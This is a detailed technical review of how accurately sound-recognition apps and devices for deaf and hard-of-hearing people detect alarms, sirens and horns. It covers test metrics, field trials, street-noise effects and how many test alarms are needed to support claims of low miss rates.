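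Some wrong labels are more harmful than others. A horn reported as a siren still prompts a pedestrian to check the road, but a smoke alarm reported as an alarm clock gives a sleeper a reason to stay in bed. In the three-week trial of HomeSound in four homes, one participant's watch missed a knock at the door but reported her dog barking in response, so she went to look. Another participant kept checking the microwave because the system had mistaken a kitchen fan for it. Once people have learned to distrust the labels, they can often work out what happened from a wrong one.

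In the HomeSound trial, the system recognised door knocks correctly at first, so one couple's hearing children stopped telling their parents about visitors. When it later missed a knock, the visitor kept knocking until one of the children came to ask why nobody had opened the door.

SoundWatch's overall accuracy is a poor guide even to which network best recognises a particular warning. ResNet-lite scored 65.1% on all 20 sounds, 16 percentage points below VGG-lite, yet both recognised about 90% of sirens in the ten-sound test. ResNet-lite recognised only about 70% of hazard alarms. MobileNet, the fastest network, recognised about 40% of hazard alarms, sirens and horns, and gave no alert for roughly a tenth of the hazard alarms.

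The matrix is less informative about false alarms. Most of the false siren alerts came from hazard alarms, but only because the researchers played as many hazard alarms as sirens. At home, almost all false alerts will come from everyday sounds, which made up only a fifth of this test. The network labelled less than 5% of those sounds as hazard alarms. HomeSound's tablets detected about 3,300 sounds a day in each home during the trial. If a device mistook even 1% of them for fire alarms, the household would get about 33 false fire alerts a day.

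### Google, Apple and SoundWatch on the same clips

Before their field trial of SoundWatch, Huang and colleagues compared it with the sound-recognition models that Google and Apple had released to developers, using the same 540 clips. Google's model scored 83.6%, SoundWatch 81.2% and Apple's model 80.3%. Google's model therefore got about 18 more clips right than Apple's, and SoundWatch got about five more than Apple's. Huang and colleagues reasonably called the three comparable.

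The 2023 paper lists SoundWatch's network as MobileNetV2, with an accuracy of 81.2% and a standard deviation of 5.8%. In the 2020 paper, both figures belong to VGG-lite, and a network called MobileNet scored 26.5%. The 2023 paper therefore almost certainly reports VGG-lite's result under the wrong name.

This comparison is useful because outside researchers tested both companies' models on recordings that neither company had chosen. But it is three years old, and the researchers tested the models without the rest of the product. A phone's alert threshold, its listening schedule and where its owner keeps it all affect which sounds she misses, but the 83.6% doesn't account for them. The averages also don't show how well each model recognised alarms, sirens and horns.

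### ProtoSound: choosing among five sounds

The accuracy figures in *ProtoSound* are higher than those for either earlier system, but the test was easier. Jain and colleagues gave the app five example clips of each of five sounds, then had it sort 75 more clips among those five. They repeated this with 100 random selections. The app averaged 88.9%, compared with 79.2% for the standard version of its method and 70.6% for a conventional network retrained on the same examples. Guessing would score 20% on this test but only 5% on SoundWatch's 20 sounds, so the 88.9% does not show that ProtoSound is better than SoundWatch.

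Jain and colleagues also reused their test clips, combining the recordings from the two earlier projects into a set of 22 sounds from 21 places. HomeSound, SoundWatch, ProtoSound and the comparison with Google and Apple share recordings, including the fire alarms played through speakers, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. If those alarms were unusually easy to recognise, all four results would be too high.

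ProtoSound has no separate score for alarms because recall for a sound depends on which other four are in the selection. A doorbell is easy to recognise among a dog, a tap, a cough and a drill, but much harder when one of the other sounds is a ringing phone. Recall also depends on the other sounds in a user's own list.

Six hearing people also sorted the clips and got 91.3% right, while ProtoSound got 92.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. The listeners said some clips were nearly silent or very noisy, and some sounds were too alike. These problems put a practical limit on how well any classifier could score on these recordings. The similar scores do not mean the app is as good as a hearing person at home, who also knows what is in the oven and which direction a sound came from.

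A second test used recordings that DHH people had made around their own homes. With one training example per sound and five sounds to choose from, ProtoSound averaged 90.4% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for three of the nine participants, partly because some of their sounds were nearly identical, such as water draining from a bath and from a sink.

### From clips to continuous sound

All these tests used clips that someone had already cut around the sound. A phone on a bedside table must instead process continuous audio and determine, second by second, whether anything in it warrants an alert.

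ProtoSound's scoring method shows why the two tasks can give different results. It added up each label's scores for every second of a clip and chose the label with the highest total. Suppose a ten-second clip contains a one-second horn blast, and the network gives "car horn" 90% during the blast and 2% in each of the other nine seconds. If "vehicle running" scores 5% during the blast and 70% the rest of the time, it averages 63.5% and "car horn" averages 10.8%. The clip therefore counts as a miss, although a watch with a 50% threshold would have alerted its user.

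The opposite can happen with a smoke alarm. If "smoke alarm" scores 40% in every second and nothing else exceeds 20%, the clip counts as correct, but the score never reaches the watch's threshold, so the watch would not wake the user. Accuracy per clip can therefore be lower or higher than recall per event, depending on the sound.

To test a system on continuous recordings, researchers mark when each sound starts and stops, then compare those times with the system's detections. One method cuts the recording into equal segments and scores each separately. With one-second segments, a two-minute smoke alarm counts 120 times as much as one short horn blast, so a system could miss every horn and lose few points.

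Another method counts whole events. A detection is correct only if it starts and ends within a set margin, called a collar, of the marked times. *Improving Sound Event Detection Metrics* (Ferroni, Azcarreta and colleagues, 2020) found that collars are stricter for some lengths of sound than for others. For example, a collar of 0.2 seconds is generous for a half-second horn but almost impossible to meet for a siren that fades in, because even human listeners would disagree about when it began.

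Collars also penalise systems for splitting up a sound. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds for two minutes and the system reports each of its thirty cycles separately. None of the thirty detections has both the right start and the right end, so the system scores one miss and thirty false alarms, even though the first detection would have got its user out of bed.

Bilen and colleagues proposed counting overlap instead. Their method applies two tests:

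- At least a set share of each detection must fall within the real sound. Otherwise, the detection is a false alarm.
- The detections that pass must together cover at least a set share of the real sound. Otherwise, the sound is a miss.

With both shares at 50%, the thirty detections of the smoke alarm now count as one success. The scoring method can change results greatly, as Bilen and colleagues found when they rescored three systems from the 2019 round of DCASE, a sound-detection research competition. The table gives each system's F1 score.

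| Scoring method | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | 23.7% | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| 50% overlap | 61.4% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| 80% overlap | 37.0% | 39.5% | 43.6% |

The same detections were scored each time. System 1 scored far worse than the others under collars, mainly because it tended to split sounds, but about as well as they did under 50% overlap.

Getting the right alert promptly matters more to the user than how much of the sound the detection overlaps. If a classifier that works in one-second windows correctly detects a 0.3-second horn blast, only 30% of the detection falls within the real sound. Even the 50% rule then counts a false alarm and a miss, although the user got the right alert. A system that detects the first ten seconds of a three-minute smoke alarm and then stops covers less than 6% of it, which also counts as a miss. A system that stays silent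 for the first 72 seconds and then detects the rest covers 60%, which counts as a success. The first system would be much better for someone in a burning house because it gives the alert 72 seconds earlier.

A more useful score for alerts would be the share of alarms the device reports within a stated time, such as ten seconds for smoke alarms and one second for horns, and the number of false alerts per month.

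### What goes into the polyphonic sound detection score

The polyphonic sound detection score (PSDS) builds on these overlap rules. As explained earlier, it averages performance over many thresholds, up to a maximum rate of false alarms. Its formula is

PSDS = (1 / e_max) × ∫ r(e) de, from e = 0 to e_max,

where e is the false-alarm rate, e_max is the highest rate the tester considers relevant, and r(e) is the average recall at that rate minus a penalty for unevenness. The penalty is the standard deviation of recall across the sounds, multiplied by a weight that the tester chooses. If recall is 90% for smoke alarms, 90% for sirens and 30% for horns, the average is 70% and the standard deviation is about 28 percentage points. With a weight of 1, r(e) drops to about 42%, so the poor result for horns has a large effect. With a weight of 0, it stays at 70%.

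The false-alarm rate can include an extra penalty for wrong-label alerts, which Bilen and colleagues call cross-triggers. They reason that users may find it more annoying when a device confuses two sounds on its list than when it reacts to an unidentifiable noise. That makes sense for a smart speaker, but for a deaf sleeper a wrong-label alert can be the less serious error. If her watch labels a smoke alarm as a siren, the score counts a missed smoke alarm and a false siren, then adds the penalty. If the watch did nothing, the score would count only the miss.

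The weights and limits therefore need to suit the use, and the usual ones don't suit alarms. In their main demonstration, Bilen and colleagues set both weights at zero and e_max at 100 false alarms an hour, which is far too many for a bedroom. According to *Frequency & Channel Attention for Computationally Efficient Sound Event Detection* (2023), the DCASE competition used two versions of the score from 2021 to 2023, one with stricter timing requirements and one with a heavier penalty for cross-triggers.

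A PSDS can also depend on which thresholds the tester uses to compute it. Testers used to estimate the curve from a limited set of thresholds, and *Threshold Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Scores* (Ebbers, Haeb-Umbach and Serizel, 2022) found that the choice could severely affect the result. The paper introduced a method that covers every possible threshold.

Even a perfectly computed PSDS cannot show how well a system detects sirens alone, because the score does not exist for a single sound, as *Frequency & Channel Attention* notes. That paperуses collar-based F1 to compare individual sounds. But testers calculate the PSDS from a curve for each sound, and the curve for smoke alarms would show their recall at any false-alarm rate. Publishing those curves would help DHH users more than publishing the combined score.

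### What newer systems reach

Classifiers have improved since the 2020 networks, but it is much less clear how much they have improved on alarms, sirens and horns. The siren detector that Damiano and colleagues compared with a conventional network in 2024 is one of the few recent systems with a score for a single warning sound, and it had an F1 of 0.86 on an unfamiliar collection. SoundWatch's matrix, though old, is still the most detailed evidence among these studies for all three sounds together.

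Wu and colleagues report that UbiHearo, their 2026 phone assistant, reduces the miss rate by up to 10.3% compared with existing systems. That figure is the best case, and it is hard to interpret without the underlying miss rates. If another system missed 20% of sounds, a relative reduction of 10.3% would leave a miss rate of about 18%, while a reduction of 10.3 percentage points would leave it under 10%.

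Researchers have recently begun testing audio-language models, which can answer questions about audio and might one day replace fixed lists of sounds. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) tested five of them on 4,000 clips of conversation with another sound in the background. The background sounds came from ESC-50, a public collection whose 50 categories include sirens and car horns.

When asked to describe everything they heard, the models mentioned a background sound in only 2.9% to 29.3% of clips. They did better when the question named four possible sounds, scoring from 8.0% to 74.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Iyer and colleagues found that 75% of a sample of the wrong descriptions covered mainly the speech and omitted the other sound. This would be a serious fault in an alerting device, since people often talk or have the television on when an alarm goes off.

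The results pool all 50 categories, so they do not give a miss rate for sirens. The mixtures were also artificial, with the background sound playing throughout the speech. On 20 natural recordings, where the sound often came between words, the models mentioned it 45% of the time on average. The five models tested include GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better.

Qwen2-Audio, one of the five, belongs to the same family as the model that writes UbiHearo's advice. It mentioned the background sound in 29.3% of clips, the best result of the five, and chose correctly from four options in 60.2%. UbiHearo uses a smaller version that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but they support the decision to send sirens and alarms through fixed rules first.

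Iyer and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell if a sound was approaching, receding or repeatedly passing by, which would be useful to know about a siren. They imitated movement by changing the volume. When asked directly, the best model was right 57.2% of the time and the worst 20.2%, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On 20 natural recordings, no model scored above 20%.

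### Hearing an alarm and acting on it

An audio-language model can also recognise an alarm but take the wrong action. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) tested 28 voice systems that answer phone calls and take actions such as booking a repair. Each scenario kept the caller's words the same but changed the voice or the background, so that a different action became correct. In one scenario, a carbon monoxide alarm chirped while the caller asked for a furnace technician, and none of the 28 systems took the prescribed safety action.

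Another caller agreed to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeped in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that the rules require. All four would have received full marks on a test of recognition alone.

Describing the sound to a system in writing made a large difference. When its instructions included a one-sentence description of the background, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on all 13 calls where an environmental sound mattered. With so few calls and mostly synthetic audio, the result is suggestive at best, but it favours having a dedicated classifier detect the alarm and pass the label to the language model, rather than relying on the language model to detect it.

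These systems are phone agents that nobody sells as alerting devices, but Mangla's test design would suit such devices well. A tester could play the same recording of a family dinner twice, once with a smoke alarm in the next room and once without, and give credit only if the phone sent an alert when there was an alarm and sent no alert when there wasn't. A phone that always or never alerts would score zero.

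### Do the makers publish miss rates?

Neither Apple's warning nor the settings on Apple's and Google's phones include a miss rate, and it is unclear whether either company has published one elsewhere. The 80.3% and 83.6% figures are average accuracies from university researchers.

Users' complaints are unlikely to show how often these systems miss sounds. In a survey for *ProtoSound*, Jain and colleagues asked people who used Android's sound recognition several times a week what kept them from using it more. Too many notifications bothered 47% of them, and 22% mentioned missed sounds. Misses may be the smaller problem, but deaf users rarely find out about them.

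Both companies have released models to developers, so an independent laboratory could measure the models' recall for real smoke alarms, sirens and horns without the companies' help. The laboratory would also need to repeat the test on the phones and watches themselves, since a released model may differ from the one in the current product.

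## Whether the figures hold on real streets

SoundWatch's 81.2% accuracy is an average over different kinds of place. Jain and colleagues found that its best network labelled 88.6% of clips correctly in homes and 86.4% in offices, but only 71.2% outdoors, so the accuracy a user gets depends on where she uses the app.

### Weighting accuracy by place

To estimate a user's average, multiply each setting's share of her target sounds by the accuracy in that setting, then add the results:

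overall rate = (home share × home rate) + (office share × office rate) + (outdoor share × outdoor rate).

Someone who meets 80% of her target sounds outdoors and 10% in each of the other settings gets

0.8 × 71.2% + 0.1 × 88.6% + 0.1 × 86.4% ≈ 74.5%.

The app would get about 26 of every 100 sounds wrong for her, compared with 19 at the published average accuracy. For someone who encounters 80% of their sounds at home and 10% in each of the other settings, it would get about 13 wrong.

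The share that occurs in each setting also differs by sound. Pedestrians encounter nearly all horns outdoors, so the home and office rates hardly matter for horns. Those rates matter most for smoke alarms, which people encounter almost entirely indoors.

The 71.2% figure is an average over all the outdoor sounds, not the recall for horns alone. Jain and colleagues gave each setting its own list of sounds, and the nine on the outdoor list included drilling, hammering and passing vehicles as well as sirens and horns. The gap of 17 percentage points between homes and outdoor places may therefore reflect harder sounds as well as more noise. On the ten-sound list, the same network recognised 24 of 27 sirens and 26 of 27 horns, well above the outdoor average. That task was easier, but the result suggests that other sounds lowered the outdoor average.

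Reweighting also assumes that the rate measured in each setting applies to the user's streets. The test was done in three outdoor places, with each sound within 15 feet of the watch. A siren is most useful to a pedestrian when the ambulance is still a hundred metres away, and the test didn't cover that distance.

### Ten users for three weeks

The 2023 field study by Huang and colleagues gives the fullest account of the app in daily life. They replaced SoundWatch's network with Google's YAMNet and lent a watch and phone to ten deaf and hard-of-hearing people aged 21 to 75. The participants used the app for three weeks at home, at work, in cars, in restaurants, on buses and on hiking trails. They answered two weekly surveys, sent emails and texts about problems, and gave an interview at the end. The app also logged the sounds it recognised.

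The system recognised an average of 112.7 sounds a day per participant, or roughly 24,000 for the whole group over the three weeks. Bird sounds were the most common, followed by running water and barking dogs, but many of the bird alerts were false. Three participants found that the rustle of a jacket or shirt could set one off. Another got "duck/goose" alerts while driving on the highway, and a student's watch classified his lecturers' speech as barking.

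All ten participants reported errors, and five said the app was not ready for daily or long-term use. Six described false alarms, four described misses and three described wrong labels. Two of those who described misses said the watch sometimes failed to recognise emergency vehicles during their commute to school or work. Huang and colleagues suggest that street noise and the app's loudness cutoff, which users could not set below 40 dB, may have caused this.

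Both of these participants are profoundly deaf, so they probably knew about the misses because they saw the vehicles. An ambulance has flashing lights, so its siren is one of the few warning sounds a deaf person can tell her watch has missed. She is much less likely to find out that it missed a horn behind her or a smoke alarm on another floor. The lack of similar complaints about horns and smoke alarms is therefore weak evidence that the app detected them.

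One participant was in hospital, attached to a heart monitor, when his watch mistook the monitor for a smoke alarm. He was left wondering whether there was a fire, whereas a hearing person would have recognised the monitor at once. Two other participants said the app often mistook beeps and buzzes, including those from microwaves and a basketball court's buzzer, for fire or smoke alarms.

At the start of the three weeks, participants generally paid attention to every alert, and some went looking for the source even when they doubted the label. By the end, three had become so used to the alerts that they ignored some of them, and a fourth wore the watch less because the errors frustrated him. One of the three said that when his watch vibrated in the street, he automatically assumed vehicles were passing. If he never looked at the screen, he would have missed even a correct siren alert.

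Five participants found the watch's vibration too weak or too short even at the strongest setting, and two of them said they had missed alerts because of it. Participants also took their watches off to sleep, so the app could not have woken them for a fire at night, however accurate it was.

The study gives no miss rate, because the log counted only the sounds the app recognised. Suppose a participant's watch correctly reported ten sirens in three weeks. The miss rate would be 9% if eleven had sounded near her and 75% if forty had, but the log would show ten sirens either way. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on participants' own accounts and had no figures for how well the classifier worked in the field.

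### Field results from homes and phones

The trial of HomeSound, the tablet system for homes, left a similar gap. In the four homes where Jain and colleagues installed it, the system named 65.9% of the sounds it logged, with a range from 47% in one home to 76% in another. An unnamed sound is not necessarily a miss, since it may have been too quiet or, like a garbage disposal unit, not on the system's list. Some of the names were also wrong. The 65.9% therefore cannot be compared directly with the system's 85.9% accuracy on test clips, but the range shows how much one system's results can vary between homes.

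Conditions can also change within a home. During the trial, one household replaced its porcelain sink with a stainless-steel one, which made running water so much louder that the owner had to move the tablet further away. When guests came one evening, their noise made the same man's watch vibrate constantly. He didn't want to be rude by stopping to silence it, so he took it off, which meant it could not have alerted him to a smoke alarm.

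Wu and colleagues report better results for UbiHearo, their phone assistant. Five deaf or hard-of-hearing people used it for 21 days, during which it responded to sounds 33,880 times. By the researchers' measure, 92% of these responses were appropriate. The figure for individual users ranged from 88.7% to 99.4%.

"Appropriate" means that the user did not press a "dislike" button. Users who were busy, or who couldn't hear the sound and so didn't know the response was wrong, counted as satisfied. The 92% also leaves out misses, so UbiHearo could have scored the same even if it had missed every siren in those 21 days, because a siren that the phone fails to detect produces no response to dislike.

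The same problem affects a smaller trial of 347 responses in eight kinds of place, where users approved of 95.8% of responses outdoors and 93.9% indoors. If traffic drowns out a horn and the phone never responds, the miss does not lower the outdoor figure. The high outdoor figure therefore may not contradict SoundWatch's poor outdoor result.

### Street noise

Use on a real street can differ from a test through five kinds of distribution shift: new background noise, unfamiliar sirens and horns, a different microphone, a different mix of sounds, and the user's behaviour. The effect of background noise is the easiest to measure because a tester can add known amounts of it to a recording.

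Wu and colleagues tested how well UbiHearo's sound detector separates speech from other sounds, which is easier than identifying a siren. They scored it by average precision, which combines precision at every level of recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. The score fell from 0.991 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB to 0.954 at 20 dB and 0.922 at 15 dB.

Even the hardest of these conditions is mild for a street. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, built a virtual road to study how hearing and DHH pedestrians cross in front of automated vehicles. Their quiet street averaged 58 dB, and their loud one, beside a market and a construction site, averaged 70 dB with peaks of 79 dB. Take the horn from the earlier example, which measures 100 dB at 4 metres. The greatest distance at which it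 is still 15 dB louder than the background is

r = 4 × 10^((100 − noise − 15) / 20) metres.

This gives about 90 metres on the quiet street, 22 metres on the loud one and 8 metres during the loudest moments. A car at 50 km/h covers 8 metres in about 0.6 seconds. Horns further away than these distances are outside the conditions that Wu and colleagues tested. Some real streets are louder than the noise Xu and colleagues used, which they limited to protect participants' hearing.

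The most direct evidence that detection is worse on continuous street sound than on clips comes from a siren detector that Ramírez and colleagues designed for hearing-impaired people. It was right on 91% of test clips, but its recognition rate on continuous audio ranged from 48.5% to 70.7%. Giacomelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025), who report these figures in their review of the field in *From Large-scale Audio Tagging to Real-Time Explainable Emergency Vehicle Sirens Detection*, attribute most of the variation to changes in the signal-to-noise ratio.

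The way Ramírez and colleagues made their clips may explain part of the drop. They produced 10,000 examples by combining only three recordings of each type of siren with five samples of London street noise, so the test clips probably contained sirens and noises that were also in the training data. The lower rates may also understate how many sirens the system would report. If they count short stretches of audio, the system might miss the first few seconds of a long siren and still report it.

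Marchegiani and Newman (2018), in *Listening for Sirens*, reported an average accuracy of 94% for horns and sirens, including in very loud traffic. Their network learned to separate warning sounds from noise and identify them at the same time. But they tested it by mixing warning sounds into traffic recorded in Oxford, which does not reproduce the way a real horn echoes between buildings. The system also used stereo sound, which microphones in a coat pocket would capture poorly.

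### Unfamiliar sirens and horns

Siren detectors usually score very well on recordings their developers chose. Of the nine that Giacomelli and colleagues reviewed, eight had reported accuracies between 91% and 100%. The 100% score was based on only 600 three-second clips, and a 98% score on 70 clips. According to *Synthetic data generation techniques for training deep acoustic siren identification networks* (2024), researchers had not yet explored how well siren-detection networks perform on collections of recordings other than their own.

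Damiano and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements. A conventional network's F1 score fell from 0.98 on a familiar collection to 0.79 on an unfamiliar one. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.81. The network was ranking some ordinary noises above some real sirens, so changing the threshold in a software update would not have restored the original performance.

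Their alternative network, which follows the siren's pitch, fell only to 0.94 on the same measure. The drop was probably smaller because the rise and fall of a siren's pitch varies less between recordings than the rest of the sound does.

A general sound classifier may not recognise sirens reliably even before it is used outdoors. In *Real-Time Emergency Vehicle Siren Detection with Efficient CNNs on Embedded Hardware*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2025) found that one such classifier did no better than chance at separating emergency vehicles from traffic, other vehicles and other alarms. They then retrained it for sirens and played it 1,025 ten-second clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube sounds, as if it were listening live.

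Excluding clips found to be mislabelled, the detector missed 105 of the 843 clips labelled as containing an emergency vehicle, or about 12%. The original labels give 287 misses, or 28%, counting every clip in which the detector never became confident that it heard an emergency vehicle. The researchers listened to those 287 clips and found that 182 had no emergency vehicle in them.

The true miss rate may be higher, because the researchers describe checking only the clips where the detector had failed, which can only lower the measured rate. Some of the other 738 clips may also have had no siren, in which case the detector's apparent successes on them were false alarms. AudioSet also supplied much of the training material, so the 12% may not apply to sirens from elsewhere.

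Good results on real roads are possible when the developer controls most of the conditions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded sirens with two microphones on a car and achieved a recall of 99.16% at distances of 10 to 50 metres (*Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*). Their training and test recordings came from different days but used the same equipment and road set-up. A carmaker can keep its microphones in the same place on every car, whereas a phone has to recognise every country's sirens, often from inside a pocket or handbag.

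Evidence on horns is much more limited. Marchegiani and Newman tested both horns and sirens, but most of the other studies cover only sirens. A siren repeats for as long as the vehicle is near, so results for sirens may make horns seem easier to detect than they are.

Networks can also confidently misclassify horns they were not trained to recognize. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025) describes networks that detect passing pedestrians from the sound picked up by a roadside microphone. One network gave recordings of car horns an average probability of 74% of being pedestrians. Another, trained on a different collection that included vehicle sounds, gave them 62%. Including traffic sounds in training helped, but the network still usually misclassified horns as pedestrians.

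### Microphones, the mix of sounds and users' habits

Microphones differ in how strongly they pick up each pitch, so the same alarm can look different in the spectrograms of two phones. In the pedestrian study, networks did worse on recordings from the set-up they had not trained on. The two set-ups also differed in traffic noise, so the microphones may account for only part of the drop. DCASE, the sound-recognition competition, has tested the effect of changing devices more directly by including recordings from devices missing from the training data. But its task was to recognise settings such as parks and stations, so the results do not give a miss rate for alarms.

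The share of alerts that are false depends on how often each sound occurs, even if the classifier recognises every sound equally well. Suppose a watch reports 90% of smoke alarms and mistakes 1% of appliance beeps for smoke alarms. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its smoke alerts are correct (0.90 / 0.91). In a home with 1,000 beeps for every real alarm, it would be expected to give 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. The hospital patient was in an extreme version of this situation, with a monitor that might beep thousands of times a day and almost no chance of a fire. This kind of shift is harder to notice than noise because recall stays at 90%.

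Another difference between tests and daily life is that testers leave the microphone uncovered and the app running, which users don't always do. Huang and colleagues point out that a jacket sleeve can cover a watch's microphone, and their participants took their watches off at night.

### What the remedies gain

Developers can prepare a classifier for noisy places by adding noise to its training recordings, which is called augmentation. Giordano and colleagues compared siren detectors trained with and without augmentation, and also tried having the detector analyse a longer stretch of sound whenever it detected a possible siren. The table shows the share of siren events each version detected, after the researchers checked the results against their list of wrongly labelled clips.

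| Training | Fixed window | Window grows slowly | Window grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren collection with augmentation | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Siren collection without augmentation | 24% | 32% | 34% |
| Several collections merged | 12% | 19% | 21% |

These percentages are low partly because the scoring required detections to match the siren's timing, so they are not the share of sirens that would have triggered an alert. The differences between them are more informative. Augmentation added two to four percentage points, though part of that gain may have come from another change in the training method. Letting the window grow added up to twelve points. Surprisingly, the detector trained on the most varied material did worst, so pooling every available recording is not a reliable fix.

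The growing window suits sirens much better than horns. It starts at about 0.3 seconds and lengthens by at most 0.4 seconds for each second of suspected siren. A short horn blast ends before the window grows.

Studies of other sounds suggest that augmentation helps most when it resembles the conditions of use. In *Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation* (2025), networks trained to find animal calls were better at detecting faint calls in real recordings if their artificial training examples had included faint ones. They still performed clearly worse on real recordings than on artificial ones.

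Training on real recordings from the place of use can close more of the gap. *Can Synthetic Data Boost the Training of Deep Acoustic Vehicle Counting Networks?* (2024) reports that a network trained only on artificial traffic sounds counted real vehicles poorly. Further training on real road recordings improved its accuracy, which levelled off after about 24 hours of recordings. A network without the artificial training needed 72 to 144 hours of real recordings to do as well. A city could collect 24 hours of sound for a fixed roadside microphone, but a pedestrian walks down too many streets to collect that much for each one.

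Users can supply some local recordings themselves. In the UbiHearo trial, four participants trained the phone to recognise sounds that mattered to them: a campus chime, a television, a microwave and the clicks of a cash register. The phone recognised none of 119 occurrences before this training and 83 of 96 (86%) afterwards. It started from zero because standard sound collections rarely include these sounds. Most apps already list sirens and horns, so personal recordings would probably improve their recognition by less.

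The remaining remedy is to adjust the threshold to suit the place. Huang and colleagues suggested a stricter smoke-alarm setting for hospitals but did not test it, so its benefit is unknown. More misses might be acceptable on a ward with staff and a certified fire alarm, but not if the phone misclassified its owner's bedroom as a hospital.

### Why users still want alerts outdoors

The alerts can be useful outdoors despite their poor accuracy there. The eight people who tried SoundWatch on a campus rated its usefulness at 4.8 out of 5 in a lounge, 4.6 in an office and 3.5 at a bus stop, but all eight wanted to use it outdoors. Five said they could use what they saw around them to make up for its mistakes. One acknowledged the errors but valued knowing that "sounds are happening that I might need to be aware of", because it prompted them to look around.

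Some participants in the three-week study agreed. One said the vehicle alerts were very helpful outdoors because they let him know a car was coming. Another called the system imperfect but said it made him generally aware that something was happening. Seven of the ten thought the technology was promising.

The participants' views deserve weight because they know what it is like to walk down a street without hearing it. But the man who praised the vehicle alerts has severe hearing loss in his left ear and none in his right, so he could often have heard the car himself and checked the alert against it. The two participants who reported missed emergency vehicles are both profoundly deaf and could not check alerts by ear.

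Deaf pedestrians need alerts to traffic. Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half of deaf and hard-of-hearing teenagers had been in a traffic accident as pedestrians, two to three times the rate among hearing teenagers. Sound can also reveal a vehicle that is hidden from view. Castorena et al. (2025) argue that this gives sound detection in cars a clear advantage over cameras, and the same applies to a deaf pedestrian at a corner where a parked van blocks the view.

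Whether an unreliable alert makes her safer depends on whether she keeps looking. Let v be the chance that she notices a dangerous vehicle by sight and r the chance that her watch alerts her to it in time. If the two are independent, her chance of noticing it one way or the other is

1 − (1 − v) × (1 − r).

Suppose a deaf woman notices 80% of dangerous vehicles by sight. A watch that alerts her in time to half of those she misses raises the total to 90%. If she trusts the watch and looks around less, she is still safer than without it as long as she notices more than 60% by sight. If the watch alerts her in time to only a fifth of those she misses, she has to notice more than 75%.

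Xu and colleagues also cite a field study in which DHH pedestrians took more care around approaching vehicles than hearing pedestrians did, which suggests that many start from a high v. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured whether people looked around less once they had an app. An experiment could film DHH pedestrians with the alerts on and off and count how often they check the road.

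The alerts would also be more useful if they showed where a sound came from. Half the participants in the three-week study asked for this. Xu and colleagues cite a study that links moderate deafness to a higher risk of injury by vehicles, because people with it have difficulty telling where sounds come from. SoundWatch reports what a sound is and how loud it is, but not its direction. When a car sounds its horn, a pedestrian waits about two seconds for the alert and then has to search the whole street for the car.

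## How many alarms a test needs to show that misses are rare

A test with a few dozen alarms can reveal a high miss rate, but it is too small to show that misses are rare. A device that misses one alarm in ten still has a 35% chance of detecting ten in a row. Showing a low miss rate takes hundreds or thousands of alarms from many different places.

### The limit after a test without misses

Let m be the device's true miss rate. If the alarms are independent, meaning that the result for one does not change the chances for the next, the device detects all n of them with probability (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting

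(1 − m)^n = 0.05

gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A device that detects 100 alarms out of 100 could still have a miss rate of nearly 3%. The 95% means that if many testers calculated limits this way, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true rate.

The table gives the smallest number of alarms that supports each claim.

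| Claim | With no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose she plans to use 299 alarms, gets one miss and decides to continue to 473. A device with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the first test, but a 7.6% chance of passing either the first or the extended one. A good device can also fail the first test, since one that misses only one alarm in a thousand has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 299.

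*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives nearly the same figures for equipment under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The weakest reliability claim it covers is fewer than one failure in ten demands. SoundWatch's best network missed three of 27 sirens, so its results would not support even that claim.

They also warn that these sums are valid only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure stays constant, and the tester notices every failure. The mix of inputs in later use must be identical to the mix in the test. The software must also start each trial in the same state, which phone apps often fail to do. UbiHearo, for example, listens for shorter periods once the battery is down to 50%, so a test on a fully charged phone does not show how well the app works at half charge.

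### What 27 clips can show

SoundWatch's test had only 27 clips of each sound. The best network recognised all 27 door knocks in the ten-sound test, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 10.5%.

When the network misses some clips of a sound, the tester can calculate a confidence interval, a range that would include the true miss rate in a stated share of repeated tests. The network missed three of 27 sirens, or 11%. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 29%, so the network might miss one siren in fifty or more than one in four. Jain and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points beside the siren recall, which could make the result look more precise than it is, because the sampling error from having only 27 clips is about 6 points.

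The network missed one of 27 car horns, which gives an interval for the miss rate of about 0.1% to 19%. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for sirens, so the test does not show that the network recognises horns more reliably than sirens. Pooling the 81 clips of hazard alarms, sirens and horns makes the estimate a little more precise. Only one clip produced no alert at all, but the true rate of silent failures could still be nearly 7%.

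Ten times as many siren clips with the same share of misses would narrow the siren interval to roughly 8% to 15%. This would be useful only if the new clips were as varied as the sirens users encounter.

### Clips from the same place

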